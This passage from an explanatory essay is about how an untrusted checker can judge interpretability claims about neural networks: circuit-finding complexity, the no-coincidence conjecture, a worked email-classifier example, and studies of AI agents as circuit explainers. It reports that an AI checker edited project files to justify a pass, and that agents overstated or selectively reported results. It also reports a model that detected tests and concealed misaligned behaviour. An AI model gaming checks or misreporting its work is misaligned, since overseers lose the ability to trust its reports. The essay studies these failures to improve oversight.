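| Is there a small set that overlaps every working circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can the network lose any $k$ neurons from a given set without a change in output? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

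(NP-hard means at least as hard as everything in NP, and coNP-hard and coNP-complete are the equivalents for coNP.)

The usual ways around such results mostly fail here. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the first four questions stay intractable even when depth and circuit size are small. Settling for a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within a fixed factor of its size, doesn't help either.

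Some questions do have fast answers:

- A quasi-minimal circuit for a given input (one with at least one neuron it can't lose). Remove the neurons one at a time in any fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some step a working circuit must break. A binary search finds such a step in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The same idea works for patching.
- Neurons that respond to a concept. The checker reads each neuron's activation on two lists of inputs and keeps those that are above a threshold throughout the first list and below it throughout the second.
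- Robustness to losing neurons from a small set. With 10 suspect neurons there are only 1,023 groups to remove, so the checker can try them all. (For a claim about all inputs, the network must also have few input units.)

Popular circuit discovery methods remove one component at a time and finish in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods therefore can't be expected to find minimal circuits, but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They suggest this is one reason published circuits often contain idle parts and fail on new inputs. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues cut half the edges from the greater-than circuit with little effect.

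These are all worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. The NP-complete questions also translate into SAT problems, and SAT solvers often do well on problems that are hard in theory. A builder's certificate is useful to a checker because finding a circuit is hard, but claims about all inputs remain hard to check after the builder has finished.

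### The no-coincidence conjecture

Worst-case theory allows for networks that never misbehave but have no short explanation of why. In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center turned the question of whether to expect such networks in practice into a precise conjecture, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. He adapted the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it, applying it to logic circuits instead of numbers.

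Let $C$ be a logic circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, made of reversible gates, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program $V$, the verifier, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
&P(C) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some } \pi \text{ of polynomial length has } V(C,\pi)=1,\\
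&\Pr_{\text{random } C}\big[\text{some } \pi \text{ has } V(C,\pi)=1\big] \le 0.01
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pi$ is a string of advice that explains the circuit to the verifier. Every circuit with the property must have advice that makes the verifier accept, and at least 99% of random circuits must have no such advice.

The property is a suitable coincidence because it is very unlikely to arise by chance. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If $C$ shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros, so the chance that none does would be about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n = 10$, that is roughly 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, which fully explains why it has the property.

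Without the allowance for random circuits, the conjecture would be far bolder. If $V$ had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, it would amount to NP = coNP. To see why, take any logic circuit $F$ and build a reversible circuit that reads $x$, $y$ and $z$ and flips all the bits of $z$ unless $F(x)$ is true. When $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when $F(x)$ is true. The new circuit therefore has the property only if $F$ is never true, which is a typical coNP statement. (The Alignment Research Center's footnote has this condition the wrong way round.)

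The allowance makes the certificate weaker than a proof. Consider circuits that leave the first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of them have the property, and they look just like the other 63%. The verifier has to accept the 37%, so it will probably accept many of the others too. Acceptance would therefore mean only that the circuit's structure makes the property plausible.

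With enough facts to choose from, some coincidences will happen by luck. Jacob Hilton of ARC accounts for this by counting how many to expect. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about 10 of them will happen for no reason. The principle requires a reason only when many more than that happen.

### What it would mean, and how far it has got

Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, incomprehensible circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up its current line of research.

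But even if the advice exists, it may be impossible to find, since someone could have scrambled the network beyond any feasible analysis. Whoever scrambled it would still have a short certificate, the original network and the random numbers used, because a checker can repeat the scrambling and compare the results. No one else could feasibly find the advice, which is why ARC wants to record structure during training.

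The conjecture is hard to refute with a particular circuit, because a proof that the circuit has the property is itself an explanation. Neyman points out that a refutation could instead show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even without a proof, researchers might find a verifier that keeps working.

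Most progress has been on the statement of the conjecture. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Neyman also reports that, in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had an obvious structure that explained it.

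For neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson proposed the coincidence that no input in a chosen set makes all of the network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent, so they worked out when that happens. With ReLU, repeated layers push the correlation between two inputs towards 1, until the network gives nearly the same output for every input. With an activation function whose average over a standard normal distribution is zero, such as tanh, the correlation shrinks towards 0. Shifting ReLU down by $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4, has the same effect. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

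Work on structure itself has gone more slowly. ARC wrote in its 2026 essay that it doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Even for random networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues don't know whether estimates from the weights can match sampling when the network is very deep or narrow.

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that a program could build the advice for a network while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

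Checking the advice would take much more computation. Suppose a builder tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The true explanation is that the output is strange by chance, and the advice can include this only as an unproven assertion. ARC estimates that verifying such assertions would make the algorithm run longer by a factor of the network's size, which is at least 124 million for GPT-2 small. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible and accepts advice that nobody can verify. An independent checker needs advice that can be verified, so on this approach checking could take far more computation than producing.

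### Proofs that AI systems write

AI has greatly changed the first two costs. When a language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, an expert has to look for mistakes. If it writes the proof in Lean, the kernel automatically rejects invalid proofs, so the model can make thousands of failed attempts without wasting anyone's time.

The best-known example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is about a century of work for one agent. The solution came with a computer-checked proof, which a sceptic can run through a proof checker without repeating the search.

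AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main library. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, while mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Stating intermediate results made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

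So part of the saving for the builder becomes extra work for the checker. This hardly matters if the checker is a kernel, since computing time is cheap, but it matters to a person who wants to understand the proof. (Aryal attributes most of the extra length to heavier use of automated tools. Without those, OpenAI's proofs are no more compressible than mathlib's.)

An AI system could help with compact proofs by writing the soundness argument $Q$ in Lean, so that the checker would run Lean's kernel instead of reading several pages of mathematics. It could also try many versions of the program $C$ and keep the one with the best bound. Neither use requires the AI system to understand the network correctly, because a mistaken idea about the mechanism can only lower the bound. But AI can't shorten a proof below what the network's structure allows, so structureless noise would still force a choice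 between a long proof and a loose bound.

There seem to be few cases of AI writing proofs about networks. One project, described on the funding site Manifund, uses several frontier models to propose theorems about attention and prove them in Lean. The team began with the question of how many attention heads a transformer needs to represent a given Boolean function, a rule that turns a list of true-or-false values into one such value. They planned to work from August to November 2026 and publish a library of proofs that other interpretability researchers could reuse. They reported that early runs had given them good intuitions. If the project failed, they thought the most likely reason would be that the models needed so much expert guidance that people could do the work just as well themselves.

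These theorems would be about what attention can compute with suitable weights. A claim about a trained model is about the specific weights that training produced, so proving it requires computing with those weights, as the program $C$ does.

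## Judging an artifact from a builder you do not trust

Lean's kernel can check a proof even if the builder is trying to cheat, but few claims about trained networks come with such a proof. Most artifacts contain measurements and an English sentence about what they mean. The builder chooses the wording, the data and the test, and an AI system can try thousands of combinations before submitting one. A checker who doesn't trust the builder has to make these choices instead. The checker should also assess the claim before looking at the results, because a weak claim is easier to accept after seeing a good result.

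### One artifact, step by step

Suppose a company uses a small language model to label incoming emails as urgent or not urgent, and wants to know whether the model notices deadlines. An AI agent studies the model and hands over an artifact with this claim (the example and all its numbers are invented):

> On English emails of up to 200 words, heads A to F detect deadlines and so decide the label. Replacing each remaining head's output with its output on another random email leaves the label unchanged on at least 90% of emails. When measured, the label stayed the same on 470 of 500 emails (94%).

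1. Read the statement before the evidence. The claim about deadlines has no test attached. The model labels about 80% of emails "not urgent", so a circuit that always gave that answer would score 80%. The checker therefore writes down two further requirements: at least 90% agreement on the urgent emails alone, and a swap test for deadlines.
2. Choose fresh data. The checker takes 1,000 emails that arrived after the builder submitted the artifact, so the builder can't have picked heads that happen to suit them.
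3. Re-run the test. The builder's 500 emails give 470 again, so the reported number is honest. The fresh emails give 930 out of 1,000. If the true rate were only 90%, a score that high would occur less than once in 1,000 samples. But the labels match on 784 of the 800 non-urgent emails (98%) and only 146 of the 200 urgent ones (73%).
4. Try rival explanations. Perhaps the heads respond to exclamation marks, which often accompany deadlines. The checker runs the model on plain emails, with the six heads' outputs copied from other emails. Copying from emails with a deadline but no exclamation mark changes the label to "urgent" in 31 of 100 cases. Copying from emails with an exclamation mark but no deadline changes it in 84. The checker also finds six *other* heads that preserve the label on 92% of emails.
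5. Attack the edges of the domain. On emails of 180 to 200 words, agreement is 71%. On emails of 200 to 400 words, which the claim doesn't cover but the company receives, it is 64%.
6. Say what the result licenses. Heads A to F, run without the others, reproduce the model's label on about 93% of emails like those in the sample, but on far fewer urgent or long ones.

The numerical claim passes, but the checker should reject the explanation because the heads respond more to exclamation marks than to deadlines, and other heads can also produce the label. The company should test the model directly on politely worded emails with deadlines, because the artifact gives no reason to expect the model to label them correctly.

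Empty explanations can pass a test. For example, a constant answer scored 80%, and BlockCert's copied blocks match the original without explaining anything. False explanations can also pass, for less obvious reasons.

### Several explanations can fit equally well

The second set of heads in the example is plausible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that computes the XOR of two inputs, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

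They also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements.

The problem got worse in wider networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were idle. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

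XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so matching its outputs rules out few explanations. The circuit search also tested only whether each circuit works alone, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably eliminate some of the 85. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss because interchange interventions already test the internal steps.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. Either will do for someone who only wants predictions, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to know about every other circuit that could take over.

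Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest several further criteria from the philosophy of science. One is that a good explanation $E$ should be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit to it increases

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ is the complexity of $E$. A builder who adds an exception for every counterexample gains accuracy but pays for it in complexity. Another criterion is fruitfulness, or how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. Fruitfulness is easier for a checker to use. It only takes new data, whereas different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently.

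### Explanations that hold only where someone found them

New data from the same source may still not be different enough from the original data to test an explanation. Friedman and colleagues warned in 2024 that an explanation can hold on the data used to find it and fail elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite that paper as one of several in which plausible explanations turned out to be misleading.

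An explanation that humans can read may not hold up better on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test of this using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. The company's interpretability team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but it mostly didn't.

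Published circuits have similar problems. Haklay and colleagues re-examined an analysis of how a language model keeps track of which object is in which box. The analysis described a large group of heads as fetching the right object, but they found that several of these heads didn't do so consistently. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Such explanations fall short of the standard set by Sharkey and colleagues, who say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

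A claim can also become false when the model changes. He et al. tracked a GPT-2-sized model through training. During the second half of training, the number of attention heads needed to carry the answer on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, at a 95% threshold, rose from two to three and fell back to two. The model's accuracy barely changed. A company that updates its model therefore can't assume that an old certificate still holds, even if users notice no difference.

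### Builders that search against a known test

If a test lets through 5% of false claims, a builder who tries 1,000 of them in private will find about 50 that pass, and can submit only those. If the checker repeats the test on new data, two or three of the 50 should pass again. New data can catch claims that passed by luck, but not a circuit that exploits a flaw in the score, because that circuit will pass on any data.

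*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a flaw in faithfulness scores. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on a score for how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on separate prompts (or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer). Among circuits found by four discovery programs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

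The ablation rule made a large difference. For circuits made by editing published ones, such reversals occurred in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs under resampling ablation. Under zero ablation, the rate for the greater-than task was 53.4%, which is worse than choosing at random.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to the artificial inputs that ablation feeds into a circuit. A circuit can score well because it handles these inputs well, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 reversals, though they had selected those cases. Many of the reversals under resampling are near-ties. The average gap in answers was 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points, which is small for a test of 100 prompts. But 333 reversals on the four language-model tasks had gaps of at least five points, and a builder who searches for high scores will tend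 to find such cases.

*MechRL* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning to find circuits, and warns that a faithful circuit may still be an artefact of the reward. It therefore checks that the circuit contains the components human researchers found, that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and that random circuits of the same size don't work. These checks are sensible, but a builder who has read the published analysis can aim for the same components, and most proposed circuits beat random ones.

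More varied tests are harder to exploit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether discovery gives the same result on resampled data. A checker can also keep some prompts secret and run an ablation rule that the builder didn't mention. If the circuit failed under that rule, this wouldn't refute the claim as stated, but it would suggest the builder had fitted the circuit to the original rule. Google DeepMind's team gives an example of the risk with narrow tests. A lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

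### How often AI agents get it wrong

To measure how well agents explain circuits, researchers need circuits with known answers that the agents can't have memorised. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. Their agent examined one component at a time, proposed what that component did, and tested the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test failed, the agent could revise its proposal, for up to three rounds.

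The agent then assigned each of the 163 components one of five role labels, described it in words, and said what task the whole circuit performed. Two language models scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. Human ratings of a sample largely agreed with the models' scores. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which people rated descriptions of a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

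| Model behind the agent | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The label scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. More worryingly, Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark and the worst on the real model. It often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. All four models are older than the current best ones, so the scores may be out of date.

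The agents' own tests caught some mistakes, but not most. Removing the testing stage lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Khan and colleagues found that the models other than Qwen usually based their proposals on what they had observed, but often designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, yet only 52% of its code runs finished without an error.

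They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, so a checker who marked only the final answers could not have told the two apart. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

### Whether checks catch the errors

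In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI checker that re-runs interpretability research. They tried it on 30 projects, 10 by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, code and results were consistent. Some of these failures were minor, such as repeated code or an error that the agent fixed in its next step.

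Other problems are serious. One agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit for IOI, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the agent gained nothing from the omission.

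Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The AI checker found 67 of these and 51 others, but missed 20. If all 138 problems are real, the experts missed 37% of them and the AI checker 14%. If the two also found problems independently of each other, a standard estimate suggests that about 15 more escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a well-hidden problem is hard for either to find. (Only one expert reviewed each project, and all the experts were co-authors of the study.)

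The AI checker agreed with the experts on more than 80% of its judgements when it could run the code, but versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45%. The checker usually took under half an hour to check a project by an AI agent, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

In early runs, the AI checker sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. An AI checker therefore needs some of the same precautions as an AI builder, including read-only copies of the artifact and a log of everything it runs.

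Haklay and colleagues tried a check that needs neither an expert nor an answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well an explanation groups heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. Published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and their agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. A builder that recites a memorised paper is unlikely to pass unless the paper is right. But the check covers only the grouping, so a builder could pass while describing every group wrongly.

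### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

Even an artifact that passes all these checks may establish very little. The best-proved claims so far are about toy tasks such as finding the largest of four numbers, and sceptics doubt that such results do much for safety. Their best argument is that the behaviour people worry about, such as deceiving users, has no formal definition. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that even with a safety proof, someone still has to show that the specification and the model of the world are accurate. The speaker would rather spend that effort on identifying specific threats. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could start from.

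A bound on a network's accuracy over a list of inputs needs no model of the world, though it still needs agreed right answers.

Defenders of narrow claims reply that broad ones are worse. A builder can defend "this model is honest" whatever the checker finds, because no agreed result would count against it. A narrow claim that passes a sound check is true no matter who made it, and it can be useful without being comprehensive. Proof-carrying code, for example, can rule out a class of attacks on memory, even though it doesn't show that the program's author meant well.

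Sceptics reasonably reply that engineers chose memory safety because real attacks exploit memory errors, whereas nobody has shown that deception depends on anything we can currently bound. Narrow guarantees also don't combine into a broad one if the model can produce the same behaviour in other ways, like the second way of closing quotes in Somani's model.

Google DeepMind's team prefers to judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks, and cites a case in which researchers got a useful result while far from understanding the whole model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it could often detect that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

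This is strong evidence that incomplete explanations can be useful. But that interpretation holds only if the model's behaviour changed because it was less aware of the test, not because the intervention disrupted something else. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that verifying this is a core difficulty. An outside checker could test this narrow causal claim, for instance by subtracting random directions of the same size.

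*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the search for fuller explanations by arguing that researchers can measure progress, for example by testing whether circuits are necessary and sufficient. Geng and colleagues found reversals that weaken this argument, since scores may rise for the wrong circuits.

The sceptics have a stronger case against toy subjects than against narrow claims. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly urges researchers to study problems that matter, instead of toy problems that they hope will lead someone else to a useful application. The result on refusals from He and colleagues is narrow, but it is bad news about a safety behaviour in models that people can download. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights could act on it, even though the guarantee is statistical. Nobody outside research would act differently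 if the bound for the largest of four numbers were 90% instead of 95%.
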